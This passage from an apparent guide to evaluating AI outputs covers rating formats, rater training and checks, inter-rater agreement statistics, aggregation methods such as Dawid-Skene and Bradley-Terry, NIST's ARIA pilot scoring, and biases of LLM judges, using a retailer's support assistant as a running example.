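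**Numeric scales** are quick and give each output its own score, but raters use the numbers differently and often cluster their scores in a narrow range, as the crowd workers did with the German translations. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that, in an earlier evaluation, direct 0–100 scores failed to separate many systems that error marking did separate. Scales are best for perceptions, such as how friendly a reply sounds. For truthfulness, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends extracting the facts from an output and verifying each one.

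**Pairwise comparisons** avoid the problem of raters interpreting a score of 4 differently, because raters only have to say which of two outputs is better. Evaluators can use statistical models to turn many such choices into a ranking. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 45 for ten. A system can also win every comparison and still be bad if the other systems are worse. Without a "tie" option, raters have to pick one output even when both seem equally good.

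**Best-worst choice** gets more information from each decision. A rater who picks the best and the worst of four replies settles five of the six possible pairs, since the best beats the other three and the middle two both beat the worst. A simple score for each reply is the number of times raters chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. The method suits short replies, because few people can keep four long reports in mind at once.

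**Error marking**, in the form of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), is the standard for careful evaluation of translations. A professional highlights each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then converts the marks to a score. In the version proposed by Freitag and colleagues, a perfect translation scores 0. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyse adds 25. A sentence with one mistranslation that changes the meaning, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma would score 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. Raters marked at most five errors per segment, which limits the penalty for long segments.

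The marks also show what is wrong with a system. In English-to-German translation, mistranslated words and phrases accounted for most of the gap between machine and human translations. A retailer could adapt the method by defining error categories such as false promises, missing steps and rude phrasing, and counting one false promise as heavily as several clumsy sentences.

Even professionals miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), translators reviewed existing error marks without being told whose they were. Those reviewing their own marks deleted about a tenth of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. After a second pass, separate groups of raters agreed with each other more closely. Raters who started from a language model's marks, rather than from none, also agreed more closely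 with the reviewed human marks and took slightly less time.

Raters may accept whatever error marks are already there. Riley and colleagues tested this by planting false ones, and on average raters left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. Most raters kept a smaller share than this, but one kept 79%. Evaluators who give raters a model's draft could plant a few false marks to identify raters who accept them. They should also avoid using the resulting ratings to test the same model, because those ratings are no longer independent of it.

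With **expert-written rubrics**, experts do much of the judging before the rating starts, as the maintainers do when they write criteria for FrontierCode. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build the benchmark, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value and that a grader marks it as met or not met. The values range from −10 to +10, and an answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

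For the question about paracetamol for a child, a physician might award 10 points for the correct dose and 8 for asking about other medicines that contain the drug, and deduct 9 for advising a second dose too soon. An answer that gives only the correct dose would score 10/18, or 56%. If it also gave the dangerous advice, it would score 1/18, or 6%.

Physicians disagreed even on yes/no criteria, splitting on whether an answer met the criterion in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement where criteria used evaluative language, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of it, so rewriting the criteria would probably not help much. Their analysis covered 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, and criteria written for one conversation may be easier to apply. Rubric writers can also disagree about what to include. For *HealthBench Professional*,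 a later benchmark based on clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, three or more physicians write and revise each rubric in three phases.

### Forcing a choice or accepting several answers

Most rating forms allow only one answer, even when two are reasonable. A staff member might think the refund reply could count as either "polite" or "not polite" because its tone is neutral. Under forced choice, the form records whichever one the person happens to pick. The alternative is to let raters mark every answer they consider acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls these answers a response set.

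Whether raters pick one answer or mark every acceptable one matters most when evaluators use the ratings to choose an LLM judge. Suppose that 20 of 100 replies could reasonably be labeled either "polite" or "not polite", and that human raters label all 20 "polite". One judge accepts the same answers as the raters for every reply but labels the 20 ambiguous ones "not polite", so it agrees with the raters on 80 replies. Another judge labels the ambiguous replies "polite" but mislabels ten of the clear ones, so it agrees on 90. An evaluator who chose the judge with the higher agreement would choose the worse one. If the raters and judges had marked all acceptable answers, the first judge would have matched the raters perfectly.

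Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as fluency, toxicity and factual consistency. They measured how well each judge's ratings worked for filtering out bad outputs and for estimating how common those outputs were. The usual validation with forced-choice ratings picked judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those picked using response sets. The judges also differed widely in how they chose a rating when unsure. For example, when they called a summary "not fluent", the probability that they would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

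The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the raters' response sets under a range of assumptions. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how bad the problem can get, and would be smaller if raters rarely hesitated between answers. Evaluators can often avoid the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or by telling raters how to resolve doubtful cases. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample and use it to correct the rest. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets.

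### Training and checking raters

Raters need practice with the instructions before their ratings count. In *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), two experts for each task read a manual and marked the errors in ten groups of translations. The researchers gave them feedback, and the experts reviewed their disagreements and revised their marks. After two rounds, they finished the remaining work without seeing each other's results. Working separately matters because raters who confer will agree more without necessarily being more accurate.

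Some projects test raters before hiring them. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) describes a 100-example exam on which candidates had to score at least 95% to be hired to label words missing from translations. Another professional then relabelled a random 10% of the data as a check. An exam like this makes sense when the right answers are known, but on a subjective question, such as whether a joke is offensive, it would exclude people for disagreeing with whoever wrote the answers.

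Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, catch people who click without reading. Morabito and colleagues included three. They also placed a button on the task pages that automated browser agents could find but people couldn't see, and hid unusual keywords in the pages' code to search for later in the conversations. They reviewed every submission before analysing any results and without knowing what the participant had read about the model. They replaced the ten people who failed this review. Deciding on exclusions this way stops researchers from dropping people, even unintentionally, for giving ratings that don't fit.

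Raters who use AI themselves are a particular problem when evaluators check an LLM judge against human ratings. If raters copy a chatbot's verdicts, the evaluator will be comparing one model with another and reporting the result as agreement with humans. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model on a summarising task. That figure may not apply to ratings, which involve little writing, but a copied rating is much harder to detect than a copied summary. Hidden buttons and keywords can catch software that reads a page's code, but not a worker who consults a chatbot on a phone. For important ratings, evaluators may have to pay for supervised sessions or use staff they know.

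### More items or more raters

Suppose the retailer can afford 600 ratings on a numeric scale and wants to know the assistant's average score. The replies vary in quality, with a variance of 0.8, and single ratings vary around a reply's true quality with a variance of 1.2. If *N* replies each receive *K* ratings, the variance of the average is

0.8/*N* + 1.2/(*NK*).

One rating on each of 600 replies gives 0.8/600 + 1.2/600 = 0.0033. Three ratings on each of 200 replies give 0.8/200 + 1.2/600 = 0.006. Both plans use 600 ratings, so the second term is the same, but the first term is three times as large in the second plan because it covers a third as many replies. To match the precision of the first plan, the retailer would need three ratings on each of 360 replies, or 1,080 ratings.

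If new items cost nothing, one rating per item is always best for estimating an average from a fixed number of ratings. When new items are expensive, the best number of ratings per item is √[(rater variance ÷ item variance) × (cost of an item ÷ cost of a rating)]. With the variances above, an item that costs six times as much as a rating would justify √(1.5 × 6) = 3 ratings. Medical cases that a physician has to write could easily cost that much, but support replies that the retailer already has on file would not.

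Riley and colleagues likewise recommended one rating per item in their 2024 study of translation rankings. Spreading the ratings over varied material helps for the same reason. With a budget of 900 ratings, Freitag and colleagues got more accurate system scores by rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents. The number of ratings needed depends on the task. They estimated that a reliable ranking would take 951 ratings per system for English-to-German translation and 3,720 for Chinese-to-English.

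The formula assumes that rating errors are independent, which is false when one person rates many items. Suppose that six people rate 100 replies each, and that 0.1 of the rater variance of 1.2 comes from some raters being consistently stricter than others. That part averages out over the six people, not the 600 ratings, so it contributes 0.1/6 = 0.017. The total variance rises to about 0.020, six times the original figure. With 60 people rating ten replies each, the total would be 0.005. Strictness matters much less when the same people rate both versions in a comparison, because most of it cancels out.

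Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of shared errors with a simulation that resampled real ratings. In one dataset, groups of raters had each labelled the same batch of 20 social media comments. When the simulation accounted for these batches, the number of ratings needed to detect a slightly worse model rose from 500 to 2,500 on some measures, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 on others. They recommend collecting more ratings per item than the usual three to five.

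The advice to collect many ratings per item and the advice to collect one often apply to different goals. One rating per item is enough to estimate an average. Evaluators need many more to learn how opinion divides on each item, for example whether 10% or 40% of people find a reply offensive. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a measure of how far each model's scores were from the human scores required at least 25 raters on each of 1,000 items. A measure that only counted which model came closer to the human scores on each item worked better with more items and fewer raters.

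Evaluators commonly have two reasons to collect about three ratings per item, even when they mainly want an average. First, measuring agreement between raters requires at least two ratings of the same item. Second, evaluators may need a reliable label for each item, particularly in a calibration set for testing an LLM judge. Averaging three independent ratings cuts the error variance for a single reply from 1.2 to 0.4. With yes/no labels, if each rater is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time.

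The retailer could also vary the number of ratings per reply. It could collect one rating on each of 450 replies and three on each of another 50, chosen at random, again for a total of 600. The variance of the average would be 0.0038, only slightly higher than with one rating on each of 600 replies, and the ratings on the 50 replies would give a first estimate of how often the raters agree.

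## Measuring agreement between raters and combining their ratings

When several people rate the same outputs, evaluators usually want to combine each output's ratings into one label or score. They should measure agreement first, because a majority label looks the same whether the raters were unanimous or almost evenly split.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but raters can also match by luck. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a small example in which two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. If the items are support replies and 1 means "rude", the counts are:

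| | Owen: rude | Owen: not rude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg: rude | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meg: not rude | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Meg and Owen agree on 1 + 5 = 6 of the ten replies, so raw agreement is 0.6. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is how often the raters would agree if they assigned labels at random but each kept the same proportion of each label. Meg calls 20% of the replies rude and Owen calls 40% rude, so *p*ₑ = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.09, which is barely better than chance.

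Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn from the whole set. Meg and Owen differ on 4 of the 10 replies, so *D*ₒ is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are "not rude" and 6 are "rude", so *D*ₑ, the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, is 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442 = 0.095. For two raters with no missing labels, alpha and kappa are close but not equivalent, because kappa uses each rater's own shares, while alpha pools the labels and corrects for the small sample. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes them as equivalent in this case.

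Alpha also works with any number of raters, missing ratings and numeric scales. For numeric scales, evaluators can define disagreement as the squared difference between ratings, so that a 4 and a 5 count as much closer than a 1 and a 5. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally and 0.849 with squared differences, so anyone who publishes an alpha needs to state which definition they used.

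A common rule of thumb, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats, is that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. James points out that not all researchers accept such cut-offs. One problem is that kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for false promises. Each flags five, but only two of the replies are flagged by both. They give the same label to 94 replies, yet kappa is only 0.37, because two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on about 90%. If each had flagged half the replies, the same 94% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

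Some researchers regard this drop as a flaw in the measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha may be too low or unstable when one label dominates, so it also reports raw agreement. Another option is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to rare labels. For the false promises, AC1 is 0.93. The measures can differ just as much on real data. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted benchmark items into two categories, and in one language they all agreed on 84% of the items. AC1 was 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.25.

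The low kappa is still informative, because when one rater flags a false promise, the other flags the same reply only two times in five. That is a serious problem if the retailer wants to find the false promises, but less so if it only wants to know roughly how common they are. Evaluators can show this by reporting raw agreement, kappa, and agreement on the rare label alone.

Numeric ratings have a similar problem when all the outputs are about equally good. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people graded the coherence of AI-written justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance, although 92% of their paired scores were within one point of each other. The scores varied so little that the raters had hardly any differences between outputs to agree on. Such ratings may give a good estimate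 of the average but are useless for telling the outputs apart.

### Careless raters, a vague rubric or real disagreement

When skewed labels don't explain a low agreement value, the cause may be ambiguous guidelines, lapses of concentration or ambiguous items (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026). Each needs a different remedy. For example, a bad rubric needs rewriting rather than new raters, though rewriting it won't settle differences in taste.

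Evaluators can check for carelessness by including some items twice and seeing whether each rater grades them the same way. The human graders in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave the same grade both times in 82% of cases. Their agreement with each other was only modest on some criteria, which the researchers attributed to ambiguity or subjectivity. But the check used just five repeated questions, so it could have caught only very careless graders. Comparing each rater with all the others also helps distinguish carelessness, which often affects a few people, from a vague rubric, which tends to affect everyone.

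People may also contradict themselves because they haven't yet settled on what the scale means. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On 250 of the texts, the correlations between annotators were at most 0.237. When two annotators rescored those texts, their scores had a correlation of 0.678, higher than either one's correlation with their own earlier scores. They had apparently moved towards a shared standard. Some of the improvement may be a statistical effect, since the scores changed most where the annotators had first differed most, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt.

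Reading the disputed items is the quickest way to find a flaw in the rubric. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 records of AI agents working on software with a visual interface. They agreed perfectly on whether an agent had obtained relevant information from the running program, but agreed in only two cases on whether it had misdiagnosed the fault. Many of the disagreements about such stages were between "not observed" and "unknown". The reviewers may have seen the same thing and labelled it differently, which a clearer definition could fix.

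A pilot can reveal such faults before the main study. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026), annotators tried about 50 samples, asked questions and received revised guidelines. Five people then labelled each item independently. All five chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper cites as evidence that the remaining disagreement was about real borderline cases. This is weak evidence, because five people picking at random from five labels would all differ only 4% of the time, and with four labels they never could. A better test is to have new raters label the same items under the old and new guidelines and see whether agreement rises.

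Real disagreement persists even when the rubric is clear and each rater is consistent, and it tends to follow a pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate item difficulty from lasting differences between raters and from how particular pairs of raters relate to each other. In its case study, some pairs consistently interpreted sentences alike and others consistently differed, which random slips would not produce. Evaluators need repeated ratings to separate these sources of variation well. For example, Borgohain and Mariathas attributed most of the variation in physicians' judgments to the particular case and chance together. Having the physicians grade some cases twice would have helped to distinguish the two.

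James notes that high agreement shows consistency, not validity, and that tight deadlines can raise it by encouraging superficial judgments. Labels suggested by an AI system can also raise agreement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement* (2025), a study of people labelling events in videos, treats higher agreement as ambiguous because the suggestions may have removed arbitrary differences over the exact second an event begins, or may have suppressed different interpretations of the event.

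### Mean, majority vote and adjudication

For numeric scales, the simplest way to combine ratings is to take the mean. Averaging reduces random error, so the combined score can be useful even when individual raters agree poorly. With the retailer's variances of 0.8 between replies and 1.2 between ratings of the same reply, differences between replies account for 0.8/(0.8 + 1.2) = 40% of the variation in single ratings. Averaging three people's ratings of each reply reduces the 1.2 to 0.4, so the share rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67% of the variation in the averages. But two ratings of 1 and two of 5 have the same mean as four ratings of 3, and a single extreme rating can shift the mean a lot, though the median is more resistant.

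Majority vote does the same for categories. It works well if most raters are likely to be right, but on items that fool most people, it makes errors more likely than relying on a single rater. If each rater has only a 40% chance of spotting a plausible falsehood, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time. Votes can also tie. When the three annotators in *Gold vs. Translation* chose among four kinds of knowledge that a question might require, 23 items remained tied.

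In adjudication, someone reviews the disputed items and decides on a label, sometimes after discussing them with the raters. For *CUA-SWE*, adjudication covered 110 entries on which the two reviewers disagreed, and it changed 17 of the primary labels. The primary reviewer may have been right about the rest, but adjudicators can also defer to an existing label. Hiding which label came first helps prevent this. Adjudicators should also check some undisputed items, because two raters can make the same mistake.

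Evaluators should calculate agreement from the ratings before adjudication, as both of these studies did, since afterwards the disagreements are gone.

### Dawid-Skene: estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as an expert. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates from the ratings alone, without an answer key. For replies that raters label good or bad, it works like this:

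1. Take the majority label of each reply as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater is right about good replies and about bad ones, as well as what share of replies is good.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each reply is good, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the figures stop changing.

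Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a reply is good are

(prior odds) × ∏ᵣ *P*(label from rater *r* | good) / *P*(label from rater *r* | bad),

where the prior odds are the ratio of good to bad replies overall, and the product runs over everyone who rated the reply.

Suppose good and bad replies are equally common. One rater, who is right 95% of the time, labels a reply good, and two other raters, each right 70% of the time, label it bad. The odds that it is good are 1 × (0.95/0.05) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) = 3.49, which is a probability of 3.49/4.49 = 0.78. A majority vote would label the reply bad, but it would take four of the weaker raters to outweigh the stronger one.

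The prior odds can reverse the result. If only 10% of replies are bad, and the stronger rater labels a reply bad while the two weaker raters label it good, the probability that it is bad is 0.28.

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If several share a misconception, their answers agree, so they appear accurate and a dissenting expert appears unreliable. The crowd workers who rated translations in Freitag and colleagues' study seem to have shared a preference for literal wording, so a professional outnumbered by them could have received the highest estimated error rate. Including some items with known answers helps prevent this. Evaluators also need enough ratings from each person, because an error rate estimated from ten labels is very imprecise.

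Dawid-Skene also assumes that every item has one true label. This is reasonable when raters are judging whether a refund date is correct, but on a subjective question the method will treat a consistent minority view as error and give less weight to the raters who hold it.

### Bradley-Terry: turning preferences into a ranking

Pairwise comparisons produce wins and losses, and a system's overall win rate depends partly on which opponents it faced. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, adjusts for this by giving each system *i* a strength β*ᵢ*. The probability that it beats system *j* is

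*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)),

and a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, and each difference is the log-odds of a win.

If one version of the support assistant wins 60 of 100 comparisons against another, the log-odds are ln(60/40) = 0.41. Leaderboards often convert this to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying by 400/ln(10), or about 174, which gives a lead of about 70 points. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 140, so the true lead could easily be trivial.

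The model can also predict results between systems that were never compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. This works only if a single number can describe how good each system is. Suppose there are three equally large groups of customers. From best to worst, the first group ranks the systems A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each customer's preferences are consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. The model gives all three systems the same strength and predicts an even split for each pair.

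Ratings can also depend on the mix of questions, even when the versions being compared stay the same. If A wins 80% of comparisons on refund questions and 30% on product questions, an even mix gives it a lead of 35 Elo points. With four refund questions for every product question, its lead is 147 points.

The basic model also doesn't account for ties. If evaluators drop them, a version that wins six comparisons, loses four and ties 90 gets the same 70-point lead as one that wins 60 and loses 40. Extended versions of the model include ties. Evaluators can find the other problems by comparing the predicted win rate for each pair with the actual one, and by fitting the model separately to different kinds of questions and voters.

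### One label or the spread of ratings

All these methods discard information about how raters differed. Alternatives include publishing the distribution of ratings for each item and reporting results separately for different groups of raters. James recommends reporting some measure of spread alongside agreement, and suggests that for subjective tasks, keeping the disagreement may be better than enforcing a single answer.

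The best argument for doing so is that a combined label can hide a problem that affects one group. Suppose 20% of the retailer's customers belong to a group in which 75% find a certain reply insulting, while only 5% of other customers do. That is 19% of all customers, so a majority of three randomly chosen raters would label the reply insulting less than 10% of the time. The retailer would probably never learn that it offends most of one group. James cites research that found people from different countries differed greatly in which English posts they labelled as hate speech. A single label for those posts would mostly reflect where the raters came from.

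A spread can also be misleading because some of the ratings may be mistakes. If two staff members disagree about whether a refund left on 5 March, the retailer should check the account, not report a range of opinion. A vague rubric can also produce a spread, as the "not observed" and "unknown" labels did. Small panels measure opinion imprecisely. If one of five raters objects to a reply, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all customers who would object runs from about 1% to 72%.

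Comparing groups takes even more ratings. To measure a difference between two groups to within ten percentage points, evaluators may need nearly 200 people in each. The more groups they compare, the more differences they will find by chance. They also have to collect personal information about the raters. A group's average may still be a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

Finally, someone usually has to decide what to do, such as whether the retailer should send a kind of reply. Knowing that 19% of customers dislike it does not settle whether that is too many. When the ratings are combined into a single label, that choice is built into the rule for combining them, where it is easy to miss. If the retailer sees the full spread of ratings, it has to make the choice openly, which is slower but easier for others to question.

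It makes the most sense to combine ratings into a single label for questions of fact and to report their spread for questions about how people react. Many evaluations include both kinds of question. Keeping the individual ratings takes little effort and lets others combine them differently later.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested a way of combining very different kinds of human ratings. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025), Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications' three tasks were to plan travel (Pathfinder), discuss television series without giving away plots (TV Spoilers), and suggest food that met the user's dietary restrictions (Meal Planner).

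NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a fixed script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, and in field testing, people used them for ordinary purposes. The human testers then answered questionnaires about, for example, whether the application was helpful or how many of their attacks had worked. Separately, seven trained annotators labelled faults in the dialogues, such as out-of-date information. They made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025).

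These annotations needed work before they were usable. Annotators initially recorded 185 violations of an application's rules and 445 cases without one, so 29% of the definite answers were violations. The calibrated labels had 49 violations and 218 cases without one, or 18% violations. The calibrated set is less than half as large, so part of the drop may come from which dialogues it covers. Annotators were also "unable to determine" the answer in 111 cases, which these percentages exclude.

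NIST published example scores for three applications, one for each task. These drew on 196 annotated sessions and on the perceptions of 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, according to Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, a companion paper by the NIST team. The scores run from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk that the application is not valid and reliable. The calculation has four steps:

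1. Convert the answers to the common scale and combine them for each question.
2. Combine the questions into one figure for annotators and one for testers, using the mean in most cases and the median for field testers' questionnaires.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' figures to get one result for each kind of testing.
4. Take the highest of the three results as the application's score.

Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the top level uses the maximum and the levels below use means, with medians for some field-testing data. The published numbers fit this rule. In Meal Planner's model testing, the annotators' figures for five questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, which average 6.30. This result includes no tester perceptions because a script supplied the prompts. In red teaming, the annotators' labels (3.74) and testers' perceptions (3.05) average 3.39. In field testing,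 they average 2.80 (3.56 and 2.03). The published score is 6.30, the highest of the three results, whereas their mean would be 4.16.

The table shows what determined each application's score. Each application had a different task, and NIST says that comparisons between applications are not meaningful.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Score | What determined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
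| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | Red teaming, with annotators' labels (3.52) worse than testers' perceptions (2.24) |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | Field testing, with testers' perceptions (5.00) worse than annotators' labels (3.58) |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | Model testing, with annotators' labels only |

Taking the maximum makes sense for a measure of risk, because good results in two kinds of testing can't cancel out a bad result in the third. But the least reliable result can then determine the score. Meal Planner's script had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that its high figures came from small samples. They suggest three possible explanations, and the score of 6.30 doesn't show which is right: users may have missed faults that annotators saw, the application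 may have struggled with scripted prompts, or the prompts may have been unlike real use.

The maximum of several uncertain results also tends to be too high. If the true risk were 3 in all three kinds of testing and each result had a standard error of 1, the highest result would average about 3.8. The published scores don't yet account for this kind of uncertainty, which is one reason NIST advises against using them to rank applications.

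NIST's workshop slides, *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, define the score as the whole tree of results, from individual answers up to the maximum, rather than the top number alone. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki argues that one number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance.

The TV Spoilers result shows how much the lower levels can matter. The field testers' figures for five questions were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. If NIST had used the mean there, the field-testing result would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29, and red teaming would have determined the application's score, making it 3.55.

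## Testing whether an automated judge can stand in for human raters

An evaluator can compare an LLM judge's ratings with human ratings to see how closely they agree and whether the judge could take over some of the raters' work. The result depends on both the model and the instructions the evaluator gives it.

### Building the judge

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to have a language model grade open-ended answers. They work at RAND, a policy research organisation. The methods were:

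- a single rubric, where one prompt contains the task, the scoring scale and the answer to grade;
- metaprompting, where a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail;
- a list of items, where the judge checks one required element at a time and a program adds up the results;
- criteria decomposition, where a model splits the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria;
- prompt optimisation, where a program searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

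The four benchmarks consisted of school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, answers about biology techniques, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA online. Experts had graded all of them. The judge's error was the average difference between its grade and the experts' grade, as a share of the grading scale.

The single rubric was usually the best method or close to it. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% with the single rubric, 43.6% with metaprompting and 46.9% with prompt optimisation. On the essays, metaprompting made almost no difference (13.1% against 13.4%). Dev and colleagues suspect that optimisation fitted the prompts too closely to the artificial examples. Checking items one at a time seemed to help some weaker models. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%, but GPT-4.1 did no better with it.

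In the study's main result, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker judges that used the same kind of rubric. The 9-point reduction came from the DNA tasks, where the baseline was the small GPT-4.1 nano. The larger reductions came from the harmful requests, where the baseline was Prometheus, an older open model fine-tuned for grading. The result therefore mostly shows the value of a better model. The evidence for keeping the prompt simple comes from the comparison between the five methods.

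Dev and colleagues also compared the best judge with people who had no special expertise, three for each of two benchmarks. The judge's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be due to chance. The judge also cost less than a thousandth as much. These results are a good reason to prefer it to untrained graders, but they don't show that it can replace experts. The models are also old, and none was a reasoning model.

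An evaluator can reasonably start with one clear rubric and add complexity only if it lowers the error. The evaluator should hold back some of the human-rated items for a final test, because a prompt chosen from 20 candidates will look better on the items used to choose it than on new ones.

### Position, length and self-preference

LLM judges make some errors unrelated to the rubric. They may overrate whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or text from their own model family.

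Position bias is the easiest bias to detect. The evaluator shows each pair of answers in both orders and counts the result as a tie if the verdict changes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in commercial use had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but a severe position bias, above 0.10 on the study's measure. Length bias was below 0.011 for every judge, but the study measured it with only one rubric for comparing pairs, and it could be larger on other tasks.

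Self-preference is harder to establish, because a model's own answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. Human ratings help to distinguish bias from accurate scoring. If a judge scores its own family's answers eight points higher than humans do, and other models' answers two points higher, the six-point difference suggests self-preference. Using a judge from a developer whose systems are not in the comparison avoids the most obvious conflict of interest.

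Telling the judge to ignore a feature such as length or formatting can make it ignore real differences too. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested how judges react to citations by taking pairs of answers with the same content and adding source labels and similar markings to one of them. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Extra length did not explain the effect.

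Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. This worked on the matched pairs, which the judges called ties more and more often. But the researchers had also prepared 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a necessary reasoning step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Under the second-strictest prompt, which told judges to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and they called nearly all the rest ties. Under the strictest prompt, these two judges chose it between 11% and 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

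The strictest prompt was a stress test that required ties, so its results overstate the effect of ordinary instructions. But the loss had already begun under less strict prompts. A routine check would have missed it, because the judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong.

A two-step method did better: one model call converted each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and omissions, and a second compared the records. With this method, the three judges chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at five to six times the cost. The first step probably did part of the grading, since the record listed missing support. A retailer that tells its judge to ignore polite stock phrases could run a similar check with pairs of replies that staff consider clearly different in quality and pairs they consider equal.

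### What 85% agreement leaves out

Suppose the retailer has written a rubric and wants to know whether an LLM judge can decide which of its support assistant's replies are good. Staff label a random sample of 200 replies as good or bad, and the judge labels the same replies.

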